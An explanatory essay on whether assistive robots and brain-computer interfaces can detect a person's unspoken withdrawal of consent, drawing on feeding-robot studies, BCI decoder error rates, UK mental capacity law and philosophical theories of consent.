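# Reading withdrawal of permission from neural, bodily and behavioural signals

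## Permission, its withdrawal and the signals a machine can read

Permission, or consent, is a person's agreement that allows an act toward them or on their behalf. Withdrawal, or revocation, ends that permission, so the act must stop. People mostly withdraw permission by saying so, but some people cannot speak, and anyone can change their mind a moment before they speak. Sensors can now record brain activity, bodily reactions and movement as they happen. This raises the questions of whether an AI system could reliably infer a change of mind from such recordings and whether it should act on the inference.

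Suppose a diner who cannot speak or lift a fork has agreed to let a robot arm serve breakfast. Twenty minutes into the meal, the arm is bringing a piece of melon toward the diner's mouth. The diner's head has turned slightly to the left, the lips are closed and the pulse is up. The diner may want the robot to stop, or may be reacting to somebody who has just walked into the room.

Robots of this kind already work outside the laboratory. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe an arm that mounts on a wheelchair or a hospital table. People with motor impairments have used it to eat in a cafeteria, in offices and, for five days, in one man's home. Together with a paralysed co-author, the team listed the ways a meal can depart from plan, starting with the user no longer wanting the bite and including conversations,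 coughing and buttons clicked by mistake. In response, they gave the user a web page that can pause or redirect the arm at any time, and an emergency-stop button within reach. Near the face, the arm also stops its approach if the fork meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. These safeguards require the user to work a screen, press a button or push back, and the diner in the example may not manage any of these in time.

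### Permission, refusal and withdrawal

For consent to be valid in English law, a person must agree voluntarily, know what the act involves and have the capacity to decide, according to the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), which covers everything from major surgery to help with dressing. Someone who goes along with an act they do not understand has not consented. A person can communicate a decision without speaking, for example by blinking or squeezing a hand. The diner's permission this morning was therefore valid, provided the diner understood what the arm would do and nobody pressured them to agree.

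Refusal comes before the act and keeps it from beginning. Writers on research and care use the looser words assent and dissent mainly about people who lack the legal capacity to consent, such as small children or adults with advanced dementia. Assent is such a person's willingness to go along, and dissent is an objection in any form. Section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, headed *Additional safeguards*, gives dissent legal force in research on people who cannot consent to it. Researchers may do nothing to which the person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", unless the act is meant to protect the person from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. They must also withdraw a person who indicates "(in any way)" a wish to leave the project. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) place these duties after the research has begun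 and add that the withdrawal must happen without delay.

The section distinguishes an objection to one procedure from a wish to leave altogether, and the same distinction is needed when a robot feeds someone. A diner who closes their mouth may not want this bite, may want a pause, or may want the robot gone.

Withdrawal of permission is harder to handle than refusal, for both nurses and machines. Before the meal, silence means no feeding, because feeding requires a yes. Once the diner has agreed, silence ordinarily counts as permission to continue, but a diner who had changed their mind and could not say so would also be silent. Nanavati and colleagues treated silence from their own software as a reason to stop, so the arm halts if a monitoring program fails to send an "all clear" message for half a second. A diner could not be asked to renew their permission that often during a meal.

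There is also little time, and stopping can itself be dangerous. A fork that freezes between someone's teeth may be more dangerous than one that backs out. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises doctors to stop "as soon as it is safe" if a patient indicates mid-procedure that they want this, and only then to explain the consequences of not continuing. The same advice applies to patients without capacity who show that they want a procedure to end because of pain or discomfort.

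### Four kinds of signal

An engineer could look for the diner's change of mind in four places.

Deliberate neural commands are brain signals that a person produces to communicate. They require a brain-computer interface (BCI), which records brain activity and turns it into an output such as text or a command. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2025) describes the classic method, motor imagery, in which the user imagines moving a hand or a foot and the rhythms over the motor areas of the brain weaken or strengthen in a pattern that a program can recognise. People with paralysis can also attempt a real movement or try to say a word. The diner might agree beforehand that attempting to clench the right hand means "stop".

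The best-known brain response to events is the P300, a positive shift in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare or significant. Designers can use it to detect a deliberate choice, as in a P300 speller, where letters flash one by one while the user attends to the one they want. Without such a setup, the P300 shows only that something stood out. The response most relevant to withdrawal of permission is the error-related potential, which follows when a person notices a mistake, including a machine's.

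Bodily states include heart rate, facial muscle activity and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. They change involuntarily and for many reasons. A pulse rises with fear, but also with effort or when a friend comes in. Wang and colleagues describe "passive" interfaces that estimate attention, fatigue or stress from ongoing brain activity. These estimates also count as bodily states, because they describe the person's condition rather than a message the person is sending.

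The last kind of signal is behaviour, such as pulling away, hesitating, chewing or turning the head. Human caregivers rely on it, though not always as much as they should. In *WAFFLE*, a feeding-robot study by Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), one woman with multiple sclerosis said she has to tell her caregivers that "if I'm still chewing, you don't need to pick the fork up".

Behaviour is easy to record, but a machine can easily misread it. An open mouth has had three different meanings in recent feeding robots. Many of them take it as the command to deliver a bite. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) worked with a man who could not use that command at a shared table because talking would have triggered it, so he created a new gesture, holding his mouth open for longer. The robot that Padmanabha and colleagues built paused when its sensors detected chewing, talking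 or large head movements, and diners sometimes stopped it by accident when they opened their mouths in anticipation of the food. For the next trial, the team made the arm complete its path once it came within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevented the accidental stops, but it also meant that turning the head no longer paused the fork over those last centimetres, although the robot's other safety features stayed in place.

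Any sensor that picks up a person's wish to stop also picks up other information. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a recording made to detect an imagined movement may also hold information about the person's identity, fatigue, illness or mood.

### How a decoder works

A decoder is a program trained to map recorded signals to a word, a command or a state. Padmanabha and colleagues' robot illustrates each step without brain recordings.

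1. Recording. The diner wears glasses with a motion sensor on the frame and a microphone against the throat. The sensor registers head movement and chewing; the microphone registers swallowing and speech.
2. Extracting features. Raw readings arrive hundreds or thousands of times a second, far more than the decoder needs. The software takes the latest second of data, splits it into two halves and reduces each half to a short set of numbers that the researchers chose in advance.
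3. Training on labelled trials. Fourteen people without impairments ate with the robot while strapped into a wheelchair. Six drove the arm themselves with a button. For the other eight a researcher secretly held the button and watched for the cues a caregiver would use. Each moment of data then received a label, the number of seconds until the fork reached the mouth. A small neural network adjusted itself until its outputs came close to those labels.
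4. Scoring. Given a new second of data, the network outputs a number ŷ, its estimate of the seconds until the next bite.
5. Applying a threshold. The arm moves if ŷ is at or below a threshold τ and stops if ŷ is above it. Six seconds worked best as a single setting for everyone. In use, diners could choose a setting from 1 (cautious) to 5 (assertive), and the two participants with motor impairments chose opposite ends of the scale.

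A brain-signal decoder goes through the same steps. Ha, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid BCI for Meal-Assist Robot Using Dry-Type EEG and Pupillary Light Reflex*, had users choose among four flickering lights by looking at one. The researchers recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured through electrodes on the scalp, and in one analysis kept only frequencies between 2 and 30 cycles per second. They extracted the signal around each flash, averaged these segments and measured the height of the resulting wave. For each light, a classifier then judged whether the user was looking at it. A system that combined EEG with pupil readings picked the right light 88.59% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The test used recorded data from five people.

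A decoder's labels determine what it learns to detect. Padmanabha and colleagues labelled the time until a bite arrived, so their network estimates readiness for food. None of the labels recorded whether a participant still agreed to the meal. A decoder of withdrawal would need many examples of people withdrawing permission, each marked at the right moment, and only the person withdrawing can say when that moment was. These labels are hardest to get from people who have difficulty communicating.

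### Scalp and implanted recording

Scalp electrodes need no surgery, and a headset with dry electrodes goes on quickly. But after passing through the skull, the signal is weak, usually millionths of a volt, and it mixes with electrical noise from the muscles. Chewing produces a lot of this noise, which is a problem for a feeding robot. Movement is particularly likely to disturb dry electrodes.

Implanted electrodes lie on or inside the brain, close to the cells of interest, and pick up a stronger and more local signal. They require an operation, so few people have them. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body. His implant turned his attempts at speech into words with 99% accuracy over two years of independent daily use.

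For a plain "stop", the closer comparison is with detectors of a single attempted movement. *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* summarises earlier scalp systems that monitored continuously for an intended movement. They detected 67–85% of the movements and produced between 0.5 and 2.8 false detections a minute. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* used electrodes on the surface of the brain. Its detector identified 93% of one man's attempted grasps on a medical communication board, with no false detections, and a click typically appeared 1.23 seconds after the movement began. The gap between the two sets of numbers suggests how much a continuous stop detector would gain from a cleaner signal, but it does not measure the advantage of surgery, because the tasks differed and the second result comes from one person in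 one session.

### Counting the errors

At any moment the diner's permission either stands or has ended, and the robot either continues or halts. That gives four outcomes.

| | Robot halts | Robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission has ended** | Correct stop | Missed withdrawal |
| **Permission still stands** | False stop | Correct continuation |

The table does not include false permission, an error in which the system infers a permission that the person never gave. A system can make this error if it also restarts the arm on its own inference, but not if it can only halt the arm.

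Sensitivity is the share of withdrawals that the system detects, or correct stops divided by the sum of correct stops and missed withdrawals. Specificity is the share of moments without a withdrawal in which the system correctly continues, or correct continuations divided by the sum of correct continuations and false stops. Changing the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other.

Decoders that produce text have their own measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words the decoder got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person meant to say. It treats all words alike, so turning "don't stop" into "stop" counts as one error, the same as dropping a "the". It also isn't comparable with a score like that of Ha and colleagues. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, observe that picking from a list, recovering the gist and transcribing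 exact words need different tests even when they all produce text, so they do not pool scores across tasks.

False activations per hour measure how often a system acts when the user has sent no command. A low percentage error rate can hide how frequent these are. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites a brain- and eye-controlled robot arm with 92.4% accuracy and a false positive rate of 1.25% in a spelling task. If a stop detector made a decision every second and erred at that rate, it would produce about 45 false stops an hour. The review also recommends measuring how such errors accumulate over hours and days, which short laboratory sessions do not show.

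In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) studied a woman who could not move her limbs or speak and operated a computer at home by attempting to tap her fingers. Her decoder was highly accurate during the day. The researchers then ran the same decoder on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the system, so every command it detected was false. It produced 245 unintended clicks an hour, about one every 15 seconds, plus 13 unintended "escape" commands, which could call a caregiver. Her brain signals at night differed from those used to tune the decoder.

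The team then built a night mode. To call for help, she had to alternate four seconds of attempted hand movement with four seconds of rest, in time with her ventilator, for about a minute and a half. False calls occurred on 8% of the 337 logged nights and missed calls on 15%. She found the delay acceptable for a night call, but it would be far too long for stopping an approaching fork. The log depended on her answers, because after each call a caregiver asked whether she had meant it. As her disease advanced, she found it harder to answer, and the caregivers stopped keeping the log because they could no longer tell which calls she had intended.

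Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, combines the four outcomes into one number, which can be very misleading for a rare event like withdrawal. Suppose the robot decides once a second whether to stop during a half-hour meal, making 1,800 decisions, and the diner wants it to stop during five of those seconds. A robot that never stops is right 1,795 times, so it has an accuracy of 99.7% despite a sensitivity of zero. A robot that catches all five seconds and has a specificity of 99% makes about 18 false stops, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.0%.

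Published accuracy figures need to be read with the same care. With the best threshold for each person, the decoder of Padmanabha and colleagues matched participants' chosen arm movements 70% of the time, compared with 40% for a rule of always moving forward. But a rule of never moving would then be right 60% of the time, which is a harder baseline to beat. The accuracy figure can also understate how well a system works, because many different timings suit a diner. All 15 people who later tried the robot while eating alone called its timing appropriate. At a shared table, two of the 15 did not, and one participant complained of a robot "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

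Better decoders would reduce these errors but would not settle what a system should do with the signals. There are three main views on this. The first is that a machine that can detect an unspoken wish to stop should act on it, because waiting for a message fails people who cannot send one. The second is that only a deliberate act should count as withdrawing permission, because a bodily or neural reaction is not yet a decision. The third is that people have a right not to have their minds read, so recording the signals needs its own justification, however well the machine would use them.

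## The case for acting on signals a person did not choose to send

Letting a machine act on unspoken signals is easiest to defend for people who cannot send any other kind. Many people with advanced ALS communicate through an eye-gaze device, which tracks their eyes as they look at letters on a screen. The device fails some of them because they cannot hold their head still, a medicine has widened their pupils, or their eye muscles tire. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* (Vansteensel, Klein and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 10–17% of people with ALS cannot communicate at all. That range comes from two studies, one that surveyed patients in Japan and one that examined patients on invasive ventilators. The share is probably lower in most countries, because ventilators keep people alive into the later stages of the disease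 and around 30% of Japanese patients use one, compared with 6% in the United States.

If a machine waits for a deliberate signal from people who may be unable to send one, it treats everything they feel after first consenting as agreement. *A note on ethical aspects of BCI* (Haselager, Vlek and colleagues, 2009) raised this problem for research with locked-in patients, who are conscious but can move little more than their eyes, if that. They have the right to change their mind during a study but may be unable or reluctant to say so. Researchers should therefore ask for consent again at intervals and make every reasonable effort to interpret whatever signals remain.

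Some of these people may not need a machine to infer what they want. Vansteensel and colleagues mention a person with no remaining muscle movement who spelled out sentences through implanted electrodes. A working implant restores deliberate communication, so the argument applies only to people who have no such means of communicating or cannot use it.

Speed also matters to people who can speak. To press a stop button, the diner with the feeding robot has to notice that something is wrong, decide to object and then move. A reaction in the brain or body can begin when the diner notices the problem. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm, and they describe EEG as "a continuous, low-latency window into users' internal states". However, their decoder scored two-second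 recordings, timed from the event the person was reacting to. A stop detector that had to wait for two seconds of data would lose much of its speed advantage over the button. The implanted detector of attempted grasps took little more than a second, but its user first had to decide to move.

Kim and colleagues also want to save people effort. Robots that learn from people usually need button presses, ratings or comparisons, which take concentration and interrupt what the person is doing. They did not measure this burden, since they replayed old EEG recordings from 12 people, but it is easy to imagine for a diner who has to approve every bite while talking to a friend. Someone who objects with their eyes may become too tired to do so before the end of the day.

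An emergency stop is less of a burden than constant approval because it takes no effort until the person needs it. The argument from effort therefore supports unspoken signals mainly where the person would otherwise have to keep giving approval. It is also stronger for learning than for stopping, because a robot that learns from thousands of reactions can still learn well despite some misreadings, but if a robot halts on a single reaction, one misreading is enough to cause an error.

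### Consent as a state of mind

Someone who thinks that withdrawing consent requires communicating the withdrawal could still accept these arguments as reasons for a precaution. The attitudinal theory of consent goes further, holding that consent is a state of mind and that words and gestures are only ways of reporting it.

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote that people create and remove obligations "by sheer exercise of will". She set out the reasoning again in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), a review of a book by the law professor Peter Westen. Consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party because it is an exercise of the host's autonomy. A person exercises autonomy by choosing, and a choice is a mental state, so if consent gets its force from the choice, it must be a mental state too.

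The rival view is that consent is an act. Hurd objects that people who cannot act could then never consent. A person who can neither move nor speak still has a will, and Hurd thinks it would be cruel to deny that they can make a touch consensual just by welcoming it. Actions can also mislead. Somebody with Tourette's syndrome may shout "yes" involuntarily. In an American case from 1891, a woman in a line of newly arrived immigrants held out her arm without understanding that she was about to be vaccinated against smallpox. According to Hurd, the doctor who vaccinated her wronged her but deserved no blame, because he had no good reason to suspect that she had not agreed.

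Hurd was writing about criminal law, but the theory also applies to the feeding robot. On this theory, the diner's permission ends when their mind changes, and feeding them after that is a wrong even if nobody could have known. A decoder would try to detect that change directly, whereas a spoken "stop" only reports it. The decoder would also weaken the doctor's excuse of ignorance, since a company could hardly claim not to have known if its robot had recorded clear signs of refusal.

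The theory also makes the decoder's task harder, because its supporters disagree about which mental state consent is. Hurd originally identified consent with intending the other person's act. Larry Alexander replied in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* (1996) that people are often relieved when someone they have given permission to does not use it. In *The Ontology of Consent* (2014), he described consent as the state of waiving one's moral or legal objection to an act. On either account, a person can consent to something unpleasant. A patient may dread an injection and sweat at the sight of the needle but still want it, so detecting the patient's fear is not enough to show that they have withdrawn consent.

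Alexander treats outward signs merely as evidence of consent. A decoder's output is also merely evidence, since it is an estimate of a mental state and is only as reliable as its past accuracy.

If consent is purely mental, a decoder could in principle detect withdrawal of permission, but it could also detect permission that the person has never expressed, or has even denied. Hurd accepts that somebody may consent while saying "no", but allows that the law may have good reason to treat every "no" as final. So even on Hurd's theory, the rule for a machine need not match the definition of consent.

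Philosophers still disagree about whether consent must be communicated. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires outward behaviour. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise must be communicated but deny that consent must be. Dougherty observes that philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same cases, so new examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

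Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes a position between them: full consent requires one person to have a certain state of mind and the other to be sensitive to it, but the first need not communicate it to the second. If the other person is not sensitive to it, the consent is defective and something is still owed, such as an apology or an explanation. Renzo writes about how permission begins, but applied to how it ends, the account would favour a helper who watches for a change of mind over one who waits to be told.

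### A lower bar for stopping

If unspoken signals may end a permission but never create one, there has to be a reason for the difference. Sun (2025) offers one in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, starting from a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. She is terrified and repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her, but he does. In a later interview, she said that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he did.

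Sun argues that he nevertheless acted without consent. Acting on someone's body without permission is generally a wrong, but holding back after they have given permission generally isn't, so the standard should be high for giving consent and low for revoking it. Dougherty had earlier suggested that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs for it to stop, because pain and fear have distorted the patient's judgement. Sun replies that pain and fear are legitimate reasons for revoking consent, and that people tend to underestimate them in advance. Consent protects a person's experience of their own body at the time, as well as their considered plans, which is also why Sun thinks children and people with dementia should keep general control over their bodies.

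This reasoning supports a stop-only rule, under which unspoken signals may pause or halt an action but may never start, extend or widen one. The rule would prevent anyone from treating a decoder's output as permission when the person has said "no".

Sun's example also shows that fear is not the same as withdrawing consent. Jessica had expected to be afraid, and on Sun's account she revoked her consent when she said she no longer wanted to be pushed. A heart-rate monitor would probably have detected her fear before then, as it would for many people who go on to jump happily. Sun assumes that revoking consent requires communication, which may be body language, but adds that the argument could be restated for the attitudinal theory. Even then, revoking consent would require a change in what Jessica was willing to accept, which her pulse alone would not show.

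### Dissent in research ethics

Research ethics has had rules of this uneven kind for years. Under section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act, for example, the test is whether the participant "appears to object", so a researcher does not have to establish what the person really wants before stopping. The same part of the Act, *Persons who lack capacity*, also requires researchers to assume that the person's interests outweigh those of science and society. As an exception, treatment that a participant has been receiving as part of the project may continue after they withdraw if the researcher has reasonable grounds to believe that ending it would seriously endanger their health.

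These protections can cover people who think clearly but cannot express themselves. According to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* (2026), a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a decision or to communicate it by any means. A locked-in patient with a brain injury could meet that definition without loss of understanding.

Some guidance extends the principle further. King's College Hospital's *Mental Capacity Act (MCA) for Researchers* (2014), which covers participants with and without capacity, counts "any signs of distress, discomfort, or anxiety" as grounds for withdrawing them, unless leaving the study is likely to endanger their health. *A Tale of Two Capacities*, a review of the rules for children and vulnerable adults, also accepts physical signs of distress as dissent, and cites Canadian guidelines that define distress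 to include anxiety, embarrassment and acute stress.

A child's dissent counts even if the child understands little or nothing about the study, according to *Children and bioethics*. Researchers may override a young child's objection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the study offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. *Helping Them Decide*, a review of ways to explain research to minors, points out that young children may not object because they do not know they can, so a child's silence proves little.

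When someone lacks capacity, their refusal carries more weight than their agreement. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* recommends seeking such a person's assent or giving them a chance to dissent, but a surrogate must still consent to their enrolment. The stop-only rule similarly allows a signal to stop something but not to authorise it.

### Which parts carry over to a machine

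The principle that an objection needs no words or explanation also applies to behaviour. If a diner pushes away a feeding robot's fork, a camera can record what a caregiver would have seen, and there is no reason for the robot to wait for a button press as well.

Signals that nobody can see, such as a change in skin conductance or a wave in the EEG, are a harder case. The Act lets a participant show "in any way" that they want to leave, but the guidance describes only signs that a person in the room could notice. Before a hidden signal could count as the participant appearing to object, someone would have to show that it accompanies objection in that particular person.

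In the research studies, people also interpret the signs in context. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes a Swedish study that filmed caregivers helping people with dementia to move, for example out of a chair. The researchers consulted each participant's next of kin, nurse and closest caregivers beforehand. They asked the participant for assent around each recording, and a physiotherapist with long experience of dementia care watched for signs of dissent. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, an assistant on a hospital ward judged assent or dissent from patients' words, faces and body language. These observers could take account of who had just walked in or what usually upset a patient, whereas the feeding robot has only its sensors and the labels in its training data.

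People can also misread these signals. *The full spectrum of ethical issues in dementia research* lists the risk that researchers cannot tell dissent from a symptom of the disease. Haselager and colleagues warn that people who try to communicate with a locked-in patient often project their own expectations onto the patient's movements. They recommend that colleagues score a video of the session without knowing which questions the patient heard. They also suggest including "stupid questions" that everyone knows the answer to, to check whether the patient's responses mean anything.

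Engineers could apply both safeguards to a machine. They could test a decoder at moments when the diner's wishes are already known and count its mistakes. A relative at the table could also tell the robot's operators what this diner usually means by a turned head. The Health Research Authority similarly advises researchers to keep the participant's consultee, usually an unpaid carer or relative, involved throughout a series of procedures, for example by having them attend.

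The precedent is weakest when stopping could harm the person. When researchers stop filming a person with dementia, the participant usually loses nothing, but a diner whose robot stops may go hungry. The research provisions of the Mental Capacity Act do not apply to ordinary care, where the balance between stopping and continuing can be different. *Children and bioethics* notes that overriding a child's dissent is easier to defend in treatment than in research, because doctors are sometimes obliged to do things to which young children object. A pause of a few seconds does the diner little harm, so the research rules are a better guide to pausing than to ending the meal.

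Machines also make these judgements far more often than people do. In the Swedish study, the researchers left a person out if they were unsure what that person was expressing. This was practical because they made the judgement only around each recording. A feeding robot that checked every second, and stopped whenever it was unsure, might stop too often to finish a meal.

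## The case for counting only a deliberate act

One way to keep a feeding robot from stopping too often is to count only deliberate signals as withdrawal of permission. On this view, permission lasts until the diner deliberately acts to end it, such as by pressing the button, pushing the fork away or attempting an agreed hand movement. A racing pulse or an error-related potential may give the robot information about the diner, but neither withdraws permission.

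### Consent as an act

This view rests on the performative theory of consent, which some philosophers call the communicative or behavioural theory. It holds that consent requires outward behaviour, while the rival attitudinal theory treats consent as a state of mind. Dougherty argues that when the stakes are high, the behaviour must communicate something to the other person.

In *Shaping the normative landscape*, Owens (2012) treats consent and refusal, like promises and requests, as tools people use to control their rights and obligations. According to Taylor's (2013) review, Owens thinks people's interests in having this control go beyond practical ones such as coordination. If this control is valuable in itself, it matters that people choose when to use it. A machine that ended a permission as soon as it detected a change of mind would take that choice away.

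Dougherty gives an example of why the choice is worth having. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, decides it isn't worth going back for, and tells nobody. Later she thinks she is being lazy and asks for it back. Dougherty argues that the scarf is still hers, because people remain free to change their minds until they indicate a decision. A diner can likewise decide to stop, think again and take the next bite.

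The comparison has limits. Dougherty doubts that we can learn much about consent to sex from the ethics of property, and the same doubt could extend to other consent involving the body. The diner would also lose less than Harriet, since the diner could give permission again. But having to give it repeatedly would be a burden for someone who communicates slowly.

### What other people need to know

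Consent also lets people know what they may do to one another. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. If he didn't really want it, Beth will have seriously wronged him, and nothing he says beforehand can rule that out. She might reasonably refuse, leaving him without a surgeon.

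Consent solves the problem by letting Arnold take that risk on himself. But this works only if Beth can tell whether he has consented, and if consent were a state of mind, she would be taking the risk again. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is ordinarily enough to give permission, even if the person didn't inwardly mean it. Applied to withdrawal, the argument protects carers, because if a silent change of mind ended permission, a careful nurse could wrong a patient with no way of avoiding it.

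A decoder would weaken this argument by letting Beth check Arnold's state of mind, but only if it were accurate enough for her to rely on and Arnold knew what it was reporting about him. The argument from Harriet's scarf would hold even if the decoder were perfect, because people could still want room to reconsider before their thoughts had consequences.

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why people can take back consent but not a promise. Dougherty's answer is that everyone does better under a rule that puts present dissent above past consent. The rule lets people correct their mistakes. It is also easy to follow, since anyone unsure whether a person still agrees can usually ask, whereas checking what the person agreed to last week depends on memory. Dougherty did not intend this argument to favour either theory of consent, but the rule's ease of use depends on the person being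 able to answer.

### The patient who winces

Suppose a nurse is stitching a cut on a patient's hand. The patient has agreed to it, knows it may hurt and wants it finished. At the third stitch the patient winces, and their pulse and skin conductance jump.

A patient who winces while a nurse stitches a wound has not withdrawn permission under the performative theory, because the patient did not wince in order to tell the nurse anything. The patient had agreed to the stitches expecting some pain. If every wince ended the permission, the nurse would have to ask for it again after each stitch, and the wound would stay open longer. The patient would have to keep a straight face to get the treatment they had chosen. A person can also feel fear and doubt throughout a procedure without changing their decision.

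The wince still matters because the anaesthetic may be wearing off, or the patient may be about to say "stop", so the nurse has reason to look up and ask. Patients may withdraw consent even after signing a form, and NHS Scotland's *2.4 Refusal and withdrawal of consent* tells staff to make this clear at the outset. If the nurse has done so and has agreed with the patient that a raised finger means "stop", a wince without a raised finger is easier to interpret.

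A patient who jerks the hand away is harder to read, since the movement could be a reflex or an objection. The nurse should stop if it is safe and find out which it was. The doubt remains if the patient feels pressed to say "carry on", so how the nurse asks matters. Medical Protection warns doctors against implying coercion at this point and advises them to tell patients that stopping will not compromise their care.

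Under both theories of consent, the permission stands despite the wince. Under the attitudinal theory, it stands because the patient still wants the stitches. The theories differ when a patient has silently decided to stop and is about to speak when the needle goes in again. Attitudinal theorists would say that this stitch wrongs the patient, although the nurse is not to blame. Under the performative theory, the patient had not yet withdrawn permission. For most patients this difference lasts a second or two, but for someone who cannot speak or move it could last the whole procedure.

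### When a decoded state becomes a message

What counts as an act is less obvious with a brain-computer interface, because the same electrodes may pick up both a deliberate command and a passing reaction. To separate the two, the biomedical engineer Jiang argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026) that a decoded brain state becomes a person's expression only once the person has selected, recognised and authorised it.

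Besides commands, a good recording may show what someone is attending to, which movements they are preparing, and whether they are tired or upset. A word may be active in the language system as one of several candidates for what to say next. A person may prepare a movement and then cancel it, a process that experiments have investigated. A classifier may detect an emotion before the person has formed it into a position they are willing to express publicly.

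Jiang bases the requirement on social life and does not claim that a separate inner self has to approve each message. Law, ethics and ordinary conversation depend on being able to attribute statements to people who can then be held to them. It is unfair to hold the diner to a signal they never recognised as their own.

Jiang's argument is theoretical, with no new experiments, and is mainly about how fast people could communicate through an implant. Applying it to withdrawal raises a timing problem. There is usually time for someone to confirm a sentence, but a feeding robot's fork may reach the diner's mouth before the diner can confirm a wish to stop. Jiang leaves room for a faster response by separating communication from prediction and control, for which unconfirmed brain activity can be useful. The robot could therefore slow down in response to an error-related potential, provided that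 nobody treated that signal as the diner saying "stop".

Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, wrote about implants that turn brain activity into speech for people who cannot talk. They wanted users to control when the decoder runs, what it decodes and how the message comes out. The decoder should respond to attempted speech and to speech that a person imagines in order to communicate, but ignore private inner speech.

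Sankaran and colleagues expected deliberate speech to be easiest to detect in the brain signals that control the mouth and tongue, which are weak unless someone is trying to speak. Signals that carry meaning are riskier, because a decoder trained on them might also work while the person silently watches a film. The researchers knew of no experiment that had isolated the brain activity behind the intention to communicate, so they based their advice on where and when to record.

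Speech implants use language models to correct decoding errors, which usually brings the output closer to what the user meant. But a model could also finish sentences by itself, and the user might then appear to say something they had not composed. Sankaran and colleagues would let each user decide how much control to trade for speed, and they note that some settings, such as legal testimony, call for more confidence in the words.

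They also recommended a separate control signal, because decoders make mistakes. It would be chosen with the user for its reliability, and could be an attempted hand movement, a glance, a foot movement or a sound. The user could use it to approve an important message, correct an error or switch the decoding off. Being able to switch it off matters because nobody can unplug an implant of this kind. The diner could use the same signal as a "stop", since it would not depend on the robot interpreting a sentence or a mood.

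Potential users seem to like controlling an interface through deliberate effort. Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, interviewed 28 Dutch people with locked-in syndrome, who preferred attempting speech or movement to methods that rely on the brain's response to flashing lights or sounds. This only indirectly supports counting deliberate acts alone, because the less popular methods were also ways of choosing letters on purpose. The researchers also asked participants to imagine an interface that worked perfectly, so we can learn little from their answers about what people would accept from one that sometimes missed a "stop".

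### People who cannot act

Hurd objects that theories that treat consent as an act fail people who cannot act. This objection applies to withdrawal too, both for people who are completely paralysed and for those who freeze with fear or dare not object in front of someone threatening them.

Many people with severe paralysis can still act in some way. All participants in the study by Branco and colleagues could move their eyes, and more than nine in ten could move their head or mouth. But the researchers included only people who could reliably signal yes and no, so the study could not show how many people cannot give such a signal. One participant, paralysed from birth, said she could neither imagine nor attempt a movement, so a "stop" command based on imagined movement would not work for her.

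The theory can account for coercion more easily when the person receiving permission knows about it. Bolinger argues that a behaviour can communicate consent only if people can avoid it without undue hardship. Someone who says yes under threat has therefore given no permission to the person making the threat. Likewise, silence does not signal continuing agreement when objecting would be dangerous. A feeding robot is a harder case because it would not detect that the diner was afraid of a relative at the table.

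Hybrid theories try to protect people who cannot act by requiring both an inner attitude and its communication for consent. Bolinger classes Dougherty's account as a hybrid and thinks Owens's should count as one too. If both parts must last as long as the permission does, a frozen person's permission ends when their mind changes. That protects them, but it abandons the claim that only an act can withdraw permission, and Beth again cannot tell what she may do. A hybrid theorist could instead require both parts for withdrawal too, but then a frozen person still could not withdraw permission.

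Dougherty makes a more useful concession by separating whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. On Dougherty's account, it is wrong to have sex with a person who is willing but has done nothing to express that willingness, but sex against a person's will is far worse. So even someone who thinks consent requires behaviour can accept that a person's unexpressed will makes a large moral difference. That is a reason for a carer or a machine to look for signs of what the person wants.

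Another reply is to set a lower bar for withdrawing permission than for granting it, as Sun does. In one of Sun's examples, a woman in a mental health crisis begs her family not to commit her to hospital, although she had earlier asked them to do so in such a crisis. Sun thinks they may be right to commit her anyway, but that it is appropriate for them to feel guilty, because her pleas are not meaningless.

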